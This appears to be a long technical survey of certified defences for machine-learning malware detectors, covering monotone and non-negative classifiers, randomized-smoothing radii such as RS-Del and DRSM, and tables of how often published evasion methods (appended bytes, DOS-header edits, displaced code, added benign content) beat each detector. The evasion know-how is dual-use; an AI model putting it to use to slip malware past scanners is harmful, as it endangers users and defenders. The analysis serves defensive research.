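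The proof assumes that attackers do not remove anything the features record. Incer and colleagues argue that removal is difficult because malware usually needs the libraries it imports and the files it opens, but they do not claim that it is impossible. An attacker who rewrites a program to work without a library lowers a feature's value, so the first line of the proof no longer holds.

Such an assumption can fail for signatures. Microsoft reports that criminals have posed as legitimate businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates, and that the ransomware LockerGoga carried a trusted signature. Incer and colleagues reduce this risk by trusting only well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. Microsoft's monotone models do not use signatures.

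Incer and colleagues compared a monotone classifier with an ordinary one on 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014, training on earlier scans and testing on later ones. Averaged over five dates, the ordinary classifier, which used all the features, found 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%. The monotone classifier found 61.9% at a false positive rate of 1.0%. It also used fewer features, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from the missing features and how much from the monotonicity constraint.

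Defenders can recover most of the lost detection by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either does. In one such pair, the monotone classifier found 55.85% of malware and the ordinary one 69.36%. Together they found 72.87% at a false positive rate of 1.10%. The guarantee still applies to the 55.85%, because additions cannot cancel the monotone classifier's flag. Microsoft has used a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus since late 2018. Its monotone models detect less malware than its ordinary ones, but they catch some attacks that evade the ordinary models by adding harmless content.

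### Non-negative networks for raw bytes

MalConv has no hand-picked features to sort through. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to give it the same property by forbidding negative weights. The idea is easiest to see in a detector that computes

w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_dx_d

and flags the file if the total reaches a threshold. If no weight and no feature is negative, raising a feature can never lower the total. To train a network this way, a designer sets every negative weight to zero after each update. The network can then learn signs of malice but no signs of harmlessness.

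This lowered MalConv's accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%. The share of malware it found fell from 97.2% to 88.8%, while the share of alarms that were correct hardly changed. *Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) reports a similar drop in accuracy on a different dataset, from 94.98% to 90.50%.

Despite this tradeoff, the network is not fully monotone. Fleshman and colleagues still got a few files past it by appending new sections, and they traced the problem to the padding. Malicious files in their training data were shorter on average than benign ones, so the network had learned to treat the padding symbol as slightly malicious. Appended bytes replace padding and remove that signal. The researchers suggest holding the padding symbol's row in the lookup table at zero.

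Kargarnovin and colleagues identify a more general problem in the lookup table, which turns each byte into 8 numbers. Even if no entry in the table is negative, replacing one byte with another can lower some of those numbers, so a change to the file does not necessarily increase the network's input.

A repaired version of non-negative MalConv could guarantee that appending bytes never lowers a file's malware score. If the padding row is zero and all other table entries and weights are non-negative, each appended byte replaces a row of zeros with non-negative numbers. No window's output can then fall, and neither can any of the maxima that reach the final layer. The proof does not cover overwritten bytes or bytes inserted earlier in the file, which push later content across the window boundaries. Attacks in later studies evaded the original non-negative MalConv, some of them with appended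 bytes alone.

A simpler model in the same paper avoids the lookup table. Its features record which of the million most common six-byte sequences occur in a file. Appending bytes cannot remove a sequence, so with non-negative weights the guarantee holds exactly. Inserting one block elsewhere breaks up at most five sequences, those that span the insertion point. Restricting the weights to non-negative values lowered this model's accuracy from 95.5% to 91.1%.

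Kargarnovin and colleagues lost less accuracy by using features other than bytes. Their detector represents a program as a graph of functions that call one another, and counts 500 system calls and 500 text strings in each function. Requiring non-negative weights lowered its accuracy only from 97.44% to 96.41%. Appended data does not affect the detector because the data is not part of any function, and extra calls or strings inside an existing function can only raise the score.

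The network averages over all functions, so adding one with few suspicious features can lower the average. An attacker can also hide the features that the detector counts by packing the program, encrypting its strings or looking up library functions only at run time.

A designer can also give up some protection to gain accuracy. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, starts with a strictly non-negative network and then loosens the restriction. *More Is Never Less* (2026) continues the search for a guarantee with a smaller trade-off. It concerns monotone multiple-instance learning, in which a model judges a whole from its parts.

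### Inserted and deleted parts of a PDF

Monotone detectors offer no protection against edits that remove content. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) addressed this for PDFs in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. A PDF's objects form a tree, with separate branches for its pages, metadata and other content. They measure the distance between two files as the number of branches directly under the root that differ. Inserting a thousand pages changes one branch, so it counts as one change.

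The classifier's features record which of 3,514 paths occur in the tree. Inserting anything into the pages branch can switch on at most 1,195 of these, so the set of possible inputs is large but bounded. During training, interval analysis carries the whole range of inputs through the network to calculate an upper limit on the loss, and training reduces that limit along with the ordinary loss.

The last four columns give the share of malicious test files for which the malicious verdict provably survives the change.

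| Detector | False positives | One branch deleted | Two branches deleted | One branch inserted | Any insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone, 100 trees | 1.78% | 7.67% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |
| Trained against one insertion or one deletion | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| Trained against these and unlimited insertions | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |

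The monotone detector is almost perfect against insertions but almost useless against deletions. Training against both closes most of this gap, but including unlimited insertions raises the false positive rate to 27 times that of the ordinary network. The weakness against deletions also matters in practice. An attack that moved the malicious code elsewhere in the document, which the features register partly as a deletion, evaded the monotone detector on every file tested.

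Like a certified radius, these results hold only for individual files, and new malware may behave differently. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires a property to hold for every possible input. One such property is monotonicity. Another is that if the classifier is at least 98% confident that an input is malicious, changing only the features that are easy to alter cannot make the verdict benign.

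"Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties" presents a method that trains a set of logical rules, then uses an exact solver to search for two inputs that together violate the required property. If the solver finds such a pair, the method adds a constraint to rule it out and trains again. It stops with a proof when no violation remains, but it can also fail to find a suitable classifier. On a dataset of Twitter spam accounts, enforcing five properties together reduced the true positive rate by 5.4% and raised the false positive rate by 0.1%. The paper also covers websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency, but not executable files.

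### Every robust detector as a monotone one

A monotone classifier whose features can only rise under the attacker's transformations is robust by the definition of Gimenez and colleagues. Their main theoretical result is the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten in this form. In their notation, φ turns a program into features and f gives the score, and there are functions g and h such that

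f ∘ φ = (f ∘ h) ∘ (g ∘ φ),

where g converts the original features into new ones and f ∘ h is monotone.

The proof ranks feature lists by the score f gives them and lets g preserve that ranking. It also includes the claim that a robust detector's score can never fall under an allowed transformation, which does not follow from the definition. With a threshold of 0.5, a score can fall from 0.9 to 0.8 without changing the verdict.

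The argument works if it uses the detector's verdict instead of its score. The only new feature is then 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 if it does not. If the detector is robust, no allowed transformation can lower this feature, and the function that returns it unchanged is monotone. The result therefore holds, and restricting the search to monotone detectors excludes no robust one, provided the designer can find the right features. But constructing g this way requires already having the robust detector.

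ERDALT, the paper's practical method, tries to learn g from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers the CreateFile count by 1 and raises the CreateFileEx count by 1, so neither count is safe for a monotone classifier, but their sum is safe because it stays the same.

ERDALT looks for such combinations automatically. For each example, it computes δ, the features after the transformation minus the features before it. A linear layer L, which only forms weighted sums of the features, learns to satisfy L(δ) ≥ 0 for every example. A monotone network then classifies the output of L.

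If the attacker applies n transformations, the features change by δ_1 + … + δ_n in total. Since L is linear, its output changes by L(δ_1) + … + L(δ_n). This sum is at least zero, so the monotone network's score cannot fall. This proves robustness if training covers every possible δ and L(δ) ≥ 0 for all of them.

Gimenez and colleagues say that ERDALT is only empirically robust, because real training data cannot include every attack. The proof also requires a finite set of possible differences. This requirement works for a count of function calls but not for the share of a particular byte value, because adding 1,000 bytes changes that share by an amount that depends on the file's length and contents.

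For a version with a real guarantee, they chose 40 features that an attacker without the source code should find hard to lower, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. They compared these with the EMBER dataset's much longer feature list. The training set had 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign files, and the test set had 55,000 malicious and 4,611 benign files.

The AUC in the table is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the share of 200 detected malware files that stayed detected under all eight evasion methods tested, each limited to 60 seconds.

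| Features and classifier | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER, boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER, monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| EMBER, ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| EMBER, ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| EMBER features that no example attack lowered, random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| 40 chosen features, random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 40 chosen features, boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
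| 40 chosen features, monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |

Only the model in the last row is certified, and it has by far the lowest AUC. With the same 40 features, requiring monotonicity lowers AUC by 16 percentage points and raises observed robustness only from 99% to 100%. Its main benefit is protection against attacks that the experiment did not include. Whether that justifies the lower AUC depends on how much a defender trusts the list of transformations, since most of the protection in these tests came from the choice of features.

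On the full EMBER feature list, the monotone restriction does not help, because attackers can lower many of the features. ERDALT does much better. With it, 96% of files withstood the attacks, though removing its linear layer reduced that share to 71.5%. A simpler method outperformed ERDALT by discarding every feature that any of the 1,033 example attacks had lowered and using a random forest on the rest. The random forest had a higher AUC and withstood every attack.

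A result of 100% in these tests does not prove robustness. If no attack succeeds against 200 files, the true evasion rate could be as high as about 1.5%, even for the same attacks with the same time limit. Gimenez and colleagues also report no detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, so their results are hard to compare with the 61.9% that Incer and colleagues report.

### A radius among 2,381 features

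Giri and colleagues return to random copies and a radius, but work with EMBER's 2,381 features instead of bytes. They divide the features into groups of about 50. To make each copy, they keep 80% of the groups, set the rest to zero and add normally distributed noise (standard deviation σ = 0.3) to 10% of the features in the groups they keep.

If p̂ is the share of the N = 50 copies that agree with the majority verdict, the Wilson score interval, a standard approximation for estimating a share from a sample, gives the lower bound

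p_lower = [p̂ + z²/2N − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N),

where z is about 3.1 for 99.9% confidence. The paper then takes its radius from the usual formula for images with added noise,

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_lower),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 copies vote malicious, p_lower is about 0.78 and R is about 0.23.

This radius is a straight-line (l_2) distance between two lists of features, not a number of bytes. When all 50 copies agree, p_lower is still only about 0.84, and R reaches its maximum of about 0.3. EMBER's features include the file's size in bytes, and Giri and colleagues describe no rescaling. If the features keep their original units, appending one byte moves the list by at least 1, which is more than that maximum.

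The paper has no theorem that limits how far a given change to a file can move its features, which a guarantee about files would need. It says that the verdict within the radius is guaranteed whatever its code-rewriting tool does, but nothing ensures that a rewritten file stays within the radius.

The formula is not valid for this detector, even within the feature space, because its proof requires noise on every feature in every copy, and this detector leaves many features unchanged. Suppose the base classifier uses only one feature and votes malicious if its value is at most 5. For a file with the value 5, the feature is unchanged in 72% of the copies, set to zero in 20% and noised in 8%. About 96% of the copies then vote malicious, and the formula gives a radius of roughly 0.2. If the attacker raises the value by only 0.01, the unchanged copies all switch, and about 76% of the votes become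 benign, which overturns the verdict well within that radius. Decision trees, which the paper uses, contain many such thresholds.

The counting argument for masked pixels could also give a valid certificate when whole groups are removed. But each group appears in about 80% of the copies, so an attacker who alters one group can influence most of the votes. The detector would have to keep fewer than half of the groups in each copy to certify any change.

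The tests on rewritten malware add little evidence of robustness. Giri and colleagues used PyMetaEngine, which rewrites a program's machine code while preserving its function. Their unprotected classifier detected 99.77% of the original malware and 99.80% of the rewritten malware, so the rewriting did not help the files evade it. The smoothed classifier detected 99.86% of the rewritten files.

The two classifiers differed clearly only after artificial noise was added to the features. With 40% of the groups affected, the unprotected classifier detected 84.14% of the malware and the smoothed one detected 99.60%. Since the smoothed classifier had trained on similar noise, this shows that it tolerates random damage but doesn't show that it resists an attacker who chooses the changes.

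The paper also applies noise to MalConv after the lookup table turns bytes into numbers. With noise at every position, the formula for R would be valid there. But a radius of 0.3 covers a one-byte substitution only if no two rows of the table are more than 0.3 apart. Giri and colleagues report accuracy for this version, but no certified radii.

### A byte budget or a list of transformations

A byte certificate with a radius of 137 edits covers the removal of a short import entry, even if nobody anticipated that change, but it does not cover an added section of one megabyte. A monotone detector's guarantee covers an added section of any size, but removing a single import may invalidate it.

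The designer of a monotone detector also has to keep the list of transformations up to date, because a new way to lower a feature's value can invalidate the guarantee for every file. Gimenez and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on revising the analysis as attackers gain new abilities.

A scanner could run both detectors and flag a file if either does. Each guarantee would still hold for the malicious files that its own detector flags, and the combined false positive rate would be at most the sum of the two. Some attacks would remain outside both guarantees, such as one that adds a large section and also removes an import.

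## Reading a certified radius: what it promises and on what conditions

Suppose a detector that uses random deletion returns the result "malicious, radius 137 bytes, confidence 95%" for a file x. Written out in full, the claim is:

With probability at least 95% over the random copies used to compute the certificate, f classifies as malicious every file x′ that can be made from x with a total of at most 137 byte insertions, deletions and substitutions.

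The 95% refers to the certifier's sampling, not to the share of altered files the detector still catches. Unless the sample was unrepresentative, the smoothed classifier flags every file within the radius.

### Every attacker who stays within 137 edits

The certificate assumes nothing about how the attacker finds the altered file. Huang and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the base classifier, the smoothed classifier, the certification procedure and the source of randomness, and has unlimited computing power, so the guarantee holds even if the model's weights leak. Testing could not replace the proof, because even a radius of 128 bytes around a 10 KB file includes more than 10^606 files.

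The radius limits the number of edits separating the finished file from the original, however many steps or people produced them. If the radius is 100 bytes, two attackers who each change 100 different bytes in the same file exceed it, because the file then contains 200 edits. An attacker who tries thousands of changes but keeps only 50 stays within it.

Part of the guarantee carries over to nearby variants. If x′ is 100 edits from x, every file within 37 edits of x′ is within 137 edits of x, so the detector flags those files too. A variant exactly 137 edits from x is still covered, but files one edit further from x are not. A recompiled version can differ from x by tens of thousands of bytes, so it needs its own certificate.

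### A constant verdict can be wrong

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, RS-Del missed about 470 of the 6,905 malicious files in the Sleipnir2 test set. If it classifies nearly all copies of such a file with bytes randomly deleted as benign, it can issue a valid certificate of "benign, radius 137 bytes" for a piece of malware.

A benign certificate with a radius of 137 edits shows only that the file was not made by applying 137 or fewer edits to a file this detector would have flagged. Malware that the detector never recognised can receive the same certificate.

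Papers also differ in how they count the radii of misclassified files. Huang and colleagues define the radius the same way whether or not the verdict is correct, while *AdaptDel* sets it to zero for every misclassified input. In the invented test set of ten files at the start, the median radius is 110 bytes under the first definition and 82.5 bytes under the second. This difference doesn't affect certified accuracy, which counts only correct verdicts.

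### Beyond the radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact certification methods from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether any successful attack exists within a given radius. A conservative method, such as one based on smoothing, either proves that none exists or fails to certify, and it may fail even when no attack exists.

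A base classifier that labels every file malicious has an unlimited true radius, because no edit can change its output. With 4,000 copies and a deletion rate of 99.5%, the procedure still certifies only 137 bytes for it. A certified radius of 137 bytes is therefore no evidence of whether an attack with 138 edits would work.

The radius also covers altered files that no longer run or are no longer malicious, so a detector that flags every working variant could still have a small radius because it labels a few of these files benign. The guarantee does not cover working variants that are many edits away, and *AdaptDel* accordingly calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

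### Sampling error across many certificates

The 5% error level applies to each file separately. The Sleipnir2 test set has 13,904 files, so if the detector certified all of them, up to about 695 certificates would be expected to be based on an overestimated vote. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues call the share of files that pass the procedure the *approximate* certified accuracy. Huang and colleagues report 91% at 128 bytes, but in the worst case the true figure could be about 86%.

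The real gap is probably much smaller, since an unsound certificate of this kind is likely to be too large by only a byte or two. A radius of 137 bytes is justified if at least 99.68% of all possible copies get the verdict, and the procedure certifies that radius when at most 6 of the 4,000 sampled copies get a different one. If the true share is just below 99.68%, the procedure certifies 137 bytes about 3% of the time. If the true share is 99%, which justifies 134 bytes, it does so less than once in a billion times.

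The radius is more sensitive to the vote estimate when the designer lowers the share of votes needed for a malicious verdict. If the lower bound on the vote falls from 99.93% to 99.5%, the radius falls from 137 to 136 bytes with a simple majority, but from 594 to 578 bytes with a 5% threshold.

A stricter error level reduces the radius only slightly, as the table shows for a unanimous vote at a deletion rate of 99.5%. Cohen and colleagues normally use an error level of 0.1%. The last column divides an error level of 5% for the whole test set among its 13,904 files, which gives about 0.0004% per file.

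| Copies, all in agreement | 5% per file | 0.1% per file | 5% for all 13,904 files together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 126 | 113 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 137 | 135 | 133 |
| 4,000 | 137 | 137 | 137 |

With 4,000 copies, a file with a unanimous vote keeps a certified radius of 137 bytes even at the strictest level. The radius of a file with six dissenting votes drops from 137 bytes to 135. Huang and colleagues could have made a much stronger statistical claim with the same votes.

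Repeating the procedure on one file and keeping the best result weakens the guarantee. After ten independent runs at the 5% level, the chance that at least one of them overestimated the vote can be as high as 40%. Using several estimates in one certificate also requires a correction. *AdaptDel* estimates one bound for the winning class and another for the runner-up, and splits the permitted error equally between them. A malware detector with two classes needs only one bound, because the other class receives the remaining votes.

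### The ideal vote and the vote a scanner takes

The theorem applies to the ideal vote over all possible altered copies of a file. A real detector samples perhaps 1,000 of them, which may be too few to match the ideal result near the edge of the radius.

For a file with 4,000 unanimous votes, the lower bound on the ideal share is 99.925%. After 137 substitutions, the theorem guarantees a share of at least

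0.99925 − 1 + 0.995^137 ≈ 0.5025.

The ideal verdict is still malicious. But if only 50.25% of copies are classified as malicious, a random sample of 1,000 has a benign majority about 43% of the time, and the scanner then misses the altered file even though the certificate is valid. The scanner probably does much better than this worst case on most altered files, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

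Cohen and colleagues use a prediction procedure that abstains unless one class wins by a statistically significant margin. The probability that it returns a class other than the ideal verdict is at most a chosen error level. However, they point out that an attacker just inside the radius can make the detector abstain at a high rate. At a 5% error level, the votes on 1,000 copies must split at least 532 to 468 to produce a verdict. If the leading class's true share is 50.25%, the detector would abstain about 95% of the time.

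If the scanner lets a file through after abstaining, the attacker has succeeded without changing the ideal verdict. If it raises an alarm instead, some benign files will trigger alarms too. RS-Del abstained on 0.2% of Sleipnir2 files at a deletion rate of 99.5%, but on 0.8 to 0.9% of VTFeed files at lower deletion rates, which is more than the 0.5% false positive rate.

A designer can avoid most of this problem by certifying a margin, which Cohen and colleagues suggest as a variant of their theorem. This raises the required share ν in the radius formula from 0.5 to 0.55. For a unanimous file, the radius falls from 137 to 118 bytes, but within that radius the chance of a wrong majority among 1,000 copies is below one in a thousand. Keeping the full 137 bytes with the same reliability would take nearly 400,000 copies per scan.

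The scanner also has to choose unpredictably which positions to delete in each copy. If it deletes the same positions every time and the attacker knows which, the attacker can search offline for a file on which those 1,000 copies vote benign. The theorem would still hold for the ideal vote, but the scanner's result would differ from it.

### Matching the theorem to the running detector

A certificate applies to the complete detector, including any processing of the file before the network reads it. Huang and colleagues' detector reads only the first 2 MB of a file. If an attacker inserts r bytes near the start of a longer file, the last r bytes that the detector would have read move past the 2 MB limit. The detector's input gains r bytes and loses r others, so the inputs before and after the insertion can be 2r edits apart.

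Halving the radius would be safe but is unnecessary. The two visible parts have the same length n and share a common subsequence of at least n − r bytes. The general bound from the derivation of RS-Del therefore gives

share of votes after the change ≥ p^0 × (μ − 1 + p^r) = μ − 1 + p^r,

where p is the deletion rate and μ is the original share. This is the same bound as for r substitutions, so a radius of 137 still covers 137 insertions into the full file. Deletions have the same cost, because removing r bytes brings r previously unseen ones into view, and so do mixtures of edits.

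The certified radius is larger against attackers who only delete bytes, but only if the file is no longer than 2 MB. Longer files are truncated, so each deletion also brings a new byte into the input, and the radius for a unanimous vote falls from 1,297 bytes to 137.

The detector does not read bytes past the point where its input is cut off, so no number of edits there can change the verdict, but it also cannot detect malicious code there.

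For other preprocessing, the radius for the file is the radius for the network's input divided by c, the largest number of edits to that input that one edit to the file can cause. Some steps have no useful c, such as decompressing a program before classifying it, because one changed byte in the compressed data can alter everything that follows.

A certified radius depends on the detector's settings as well as its preprocessing. μ changes for every file when the score a copy needs to vote malicious is raised, and ν changes when the required share of votes changes. Either change requires recalculating the radii. Retraining also invalidates every stored certificate, because the new weights make a different detector.

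The radius a method can certify depends on its settings, so the method's name alone does not guarantee one. In their comparison with RS-Del, Gibert and colleagues say that it deletes each byte with a probability of 3%, and they attribute this setting to the original paper by Huang and colleagues. But Huang and colleagues deleted 97% of bytes in their own attack tests. At a deletion rate of 3%, the largest radius that can be certified is log(0.5)/log(0.03) ≈ 0.2, which rounds down to zero bytes. Gibert and colleagues may have meant that 3% of the bytes remain, but if their description is accurate, the detector they tested could not certify even a single edit.

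Giri and colleagues use a radius formula that does not fit their partly noised features. They also search for the largest noise level σ at which a file can still be certified, which causes two more problems. The proof requires the same σ for the file and all its neighbours, but the search can choose a different σ for each. The search also tests many noise levels on one file without reducing the error allowed for each test. A detector whose settings vary from file to file needs its own proof, as in *AdaptDel*.

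### Why the largest radius need not be the best

The numbers that different methods certify measure different things.

| Method | Changes covered | Placement | Probability | Effect of file size on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del of Huang and colleagues | Inserted, deleted and substituted bytes | Anywhere | 95% per file | None |
| Masking, as adapted by Huang and colleagues | Substituted bytes | Anywhere | 95% per file | Very small |
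| *AdaptDel* | Inserted, deleted and substituted words | Anywhere | Set by the designer | Rises with length |
| Chunk voting of Gibert and colleagues, overwriting | One overwritten block | Anywhere, if section boundaries stay the same | Certain | Rises roughly in proportion |
| Chunk voting of Gibert and colleagues, insertion | One added block | Between sections or at the end of a section or file | Certain, with corrected margins and unchanged headers | Rises roughly in proportion |
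| DRSM | One overwritten or appended block | Within the first 2 MB | Certain | Rises with the number of windows filled |

Neither a certificate for a block of 49,664 bytes nor one for 137 edits is stronger overall, because the block certificate does not cover one byte inserted at the front and the edit certificate does not cover the block.

A radius stated as a percentage of the file still depends on the file's size. RS-Del's certified radii range from 0 to 9% of the file across the Sleipnir2 test set, mainly because the files differ in size. A radius of 137 bytes is about 9% of a 1,500-byte file but about 0.014% of a million-byte file.

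*AdaptDel* compares certificates by the number of altered inputs they cover. This puts Hamming and edit certificates on one scale, but it can make a small gain in radius look large. For a 250,000-byte file, extending a radius of 137 by one more substitution multiplies the number of covered files by about 460,000. The largest improvement that *AdaptDel* reports for a median, 30 orders of magnitude, would correspond to only five or six extra bytes of radius.

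Comparing certificates by the number of altered files they cover also favours large blocks, regardless of what attackers do. For a 100,000-byte file with a unanimous vote, the block certificate covers more than 10^119,000 altered files, while the edit certificate covers fewer than 10^900.

Certified radii are comparable when they cover the same types of change, are measured on the same test files, and come from detectors with the same false positive rate. Detectors with different kinds of certificate can be usefully compared on a particular attack, for example by the share of malicious files each provably still flags after someone appends 10,000 bytes.

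### What to report with a certified result

A single certified accuracy for all files doesn't show what share of the malicious files is certified. Huang and colleagues report 91% at 128 bytes on a test set that is half malicious. Since the detector has 0.5% false positives and misses 6.8% of malware, the certified share of malicious files could be anywhere from 82 to 93%. They also plot separate curves for malicious and benign files, which show the actual share. Their certified true positive rate is the share of malicious files that the detector both flags and certifies at a given radius.

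A report of certified robustness should include the following:

- The exact set of changes covered, with the allowed operations, their placement, the unit of counting and the direction of the edits.
- The complete detector, including its weights, maximum file length, preprocessing, deletion rate or chunk length, and both the score and vote thresholds.
- The proof that connects changes in the file to changes in the detector's input.
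- The number of copies used for the verdict and for the certificate, the error level, and whether that level applies to each file or to the whole test set.
- The abstention rate for each class, and what the detector does with a file after abstaining.
- The certified radius next to the highest value the settings allow, and whether misclassified files count as zero.
- The dates, sizes and sources of the test files, and any files left out. Ponte and colleagues trained a MalConv version of RS-Del on files from 2017 or earlier. It had an F1 score of 0.96 on test files from the same collection but averaged only 0.53 on files dated 2019 to 2022. Ordinary MalConv fell just as far.
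- The time per file on ordinary hardware, for the verdict alone and with a certificate. In the same benchmark, the scores for speed imply about 1.7 seconds per verdict for MalConv with RS-Del and 0.02 seconds for ordinary MalConv.
- The share of malicious files that the detector flags and certifies at several budgets, at a false positive rate fixed in advance on separate files, together with the rate measured on the test set and the detection rate of the same network without the defence.

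## Testing certified detectors against known evasion methods

A certificate helps a defender only against attacks within its byte radius. Published evasion methods change anything from a few header bytes to megabytes of content, and most change far more than random deletion can certify. Attack tests can show how a detector performs beyond its certified radius, but the results depend on how hard the testers tried to beat that particular detector.

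### How much the methods change

Huang and colleagues measured the edit distances that five published evasion methods produced on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2. The table compares the median distances with two certified radii for RS-Del. The first, 137 bytes, is the median radius at a deletion rate of 99.5%. The second, 22 bytes, is the largest radius RS-Del can certify at 97%, the rate the team used in its attack tests.

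| What changes | Median edit distance | Multiple of 137 bytes | Multiple of 22 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields that do not affect how the program runs | 17 bytes | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Unused bytes of the DOS header | 58 bytes | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Code that moves to a new section, with do-nothing instructions in its old place | 17.2 KB | About 130 | About 800 |
| Filler between sections, or bytes after the last section | 34.7 KB | About 250 | About 1,600 |
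| Added content from benign programs | 2.10 MB | About 15,000 | About 95,000 |

An attacker who edits only the DOS header can change at most 58 bytes, because Windows needs six of the header's 64. If a detector certifies a malicious file at a radius of 58 or more, no such edit can make the detector miss that file. RS-Del can reach that radius at deletion rates of just under 99% or higher.

Random deletion cannot certify against the other three methods, but chunk voting can cover some of their changes. A typical Sleipnir2 file has about 250,000 bytes, or 489 chunks of 512 bytes. Overwriting 34.7 KB in one block would affect about 70 chunks, so a malicious verdict with a lead of about 140 votes would stand. Spreading the same bytes over several gaps can affect a few more chunks. Displaced code is harder to certify against because 17.2 KB of changes scattered through the file could touch every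 chunk. The added benign content is about eight times as long as the original file, so even a unanimous vote among the original chunks cannot outweigh it.

The more recent *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) also allows large changes, letting an attack lengthen each program by up to 5%. For a 250,000-byte file, that is 12,500 bytes, about 90 times the 137-byte radius.

### Random deletion under attack

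Huang and colleagues tested the attacks on 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed. They ran each attack five times per file, with no limit on the number of edits, and counted it as successful if any run evaded the detector. To save time, they ran RS-Del's vote over 100 copies of each file instead of 1,000.

In the table, an attacker with "full knowledge" can use the model's weights, while one with "scores only" sees just the detector's output. The last column shows transfer attacks, in which the researchers optimised the altered files against the undefended MalConv and then submitted them to RS-Del. All figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender.

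| Method and attacker's knowledge | Dataset | MalConv | RS-Del, direct attack | RS-Del, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced code, full knowledge | Sleipnir2 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| | VTFeed | 94.1% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Filler or appended bytes, full knowledge | Sleipnir2 | 57.9% | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| | VTFeed | 96.0% | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| DOS header, scores only | Sleipnir2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
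| | VTFeed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Header fields, scores only | Sleipnir2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| | VTFeed | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Displaced code, scores only | Sleipnir2 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| | VTFeed | 10.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Benign content, scores only | Sleipnir2 | 99.2% | 54.1% | 99.6% |
| | VTFeed | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |

RS-Del gives some protection against attacks that displace code, for which Huang and colleagues knew of no earlier defence. It lowers the attacks' success rate by 17 percentage points on one dataset and 20 on the other, but an attacker with full knowledge of the detector still evades it on more than half of the files.

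Against filler and appended bytes, RS-Del does much worse than MalConv on Sleipnir2 but much better on VTFeed. Huang and colleagues suggest that this method and the benign-content method change so much of the file that they drown out the malicious signal. That could explain the result on Sleipnir2 but not on VTFeed. VTFeed files are typically about twice as long, so the same number of altered bytes would be a smaller share of each file, but the paper gives no edit distances for that dataset.

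The header attacks are a weak test of RS-Del because they rarely succeeded even against the undefended model, evading detection on about three Sleipnir2 files and one VTFeed file. Huang and colleagues say that these attacks tend to fall within their certified radii. For the detector they attacked, this is true of the 17-byte change but not of the 58-byte one, because the detector's radius cannot exceed 22 bytes. They report no attacks on the 99.5% detector, so the 137-byte radius and these success rates come from different models.

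A certificate against header changes can still be valuable. The attackers in these header tests did not use the model's weights. When Saha and colleagues gave attackers the weights of their own MalConv, rewriting the DOS header let 49.5% of files evade detection.

For benign content, the direct attack on RS-Del succeeded on 54.1% of Sleipnir2 files, but the transfer attack, which uses files optimised against MalConv, succeeded on 99.6%. The direct attack must therefore have missed changes that work. Anyone who can attack RS-Del directly can also use the transfer attack, so the apparent improvement over MalConv disappears.

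Random deletion doesn't help here because it removes the same share of the malware and the added content. If someone appends 2.10 MB of benign content to a 250,000-byte malicious program, that content makes up about 88% of the 2 MB that the detector reads. At a deletion rate of 97%, a copy keeps about 63,000 bytes, of which only about 7,500 come from the malware. Drawing more copies does not change these proportions.

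Transfer attacks can also make a detector look much safer than it is. Displaced code evaded RS-Del on 0.4% of Sleipnir2 files when transferred and on 56.7% when optimised against RS-Del itself. For filler and appended bytes, the rate rose from 2.9% to 85.3%. A careful test should therefore use both transferred and directly optimised attacks, and count a file as evading detection if either works.

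### DRSM against nine methods

Saha and colleagues tested DRSM, which votes over 4 to 24 windows of a 2 MB input, on 200 malicious files that the detector had classified correctly. The vote has no usable derivatives, so attacks that needed derivatives used those of the base classifiers. The table gives the attack success rates. The attacker has full knowledge in every row except the last, where it sees only the detector's verdicts.

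| What changes | MalConv | Non-negative MalConv | 4 windows | 8 windows | 12 windows | 20 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 KB after the end | 82.5% | 23.5% | 10% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Up to 10 KB of filler between sections | 79.5% | 17% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1% | 1% |
| New bytes in a lengthened DOS header | 98% | 26.5% | 72% | 78% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Some unused DOS header bytes | 16.5% | 58.5% | 7.5% | 12% | 1% | 1% |
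| All unused DOS header bytes | 49.5% | 58% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Fields in the PE header | 26.5% | 58.5% | 10% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
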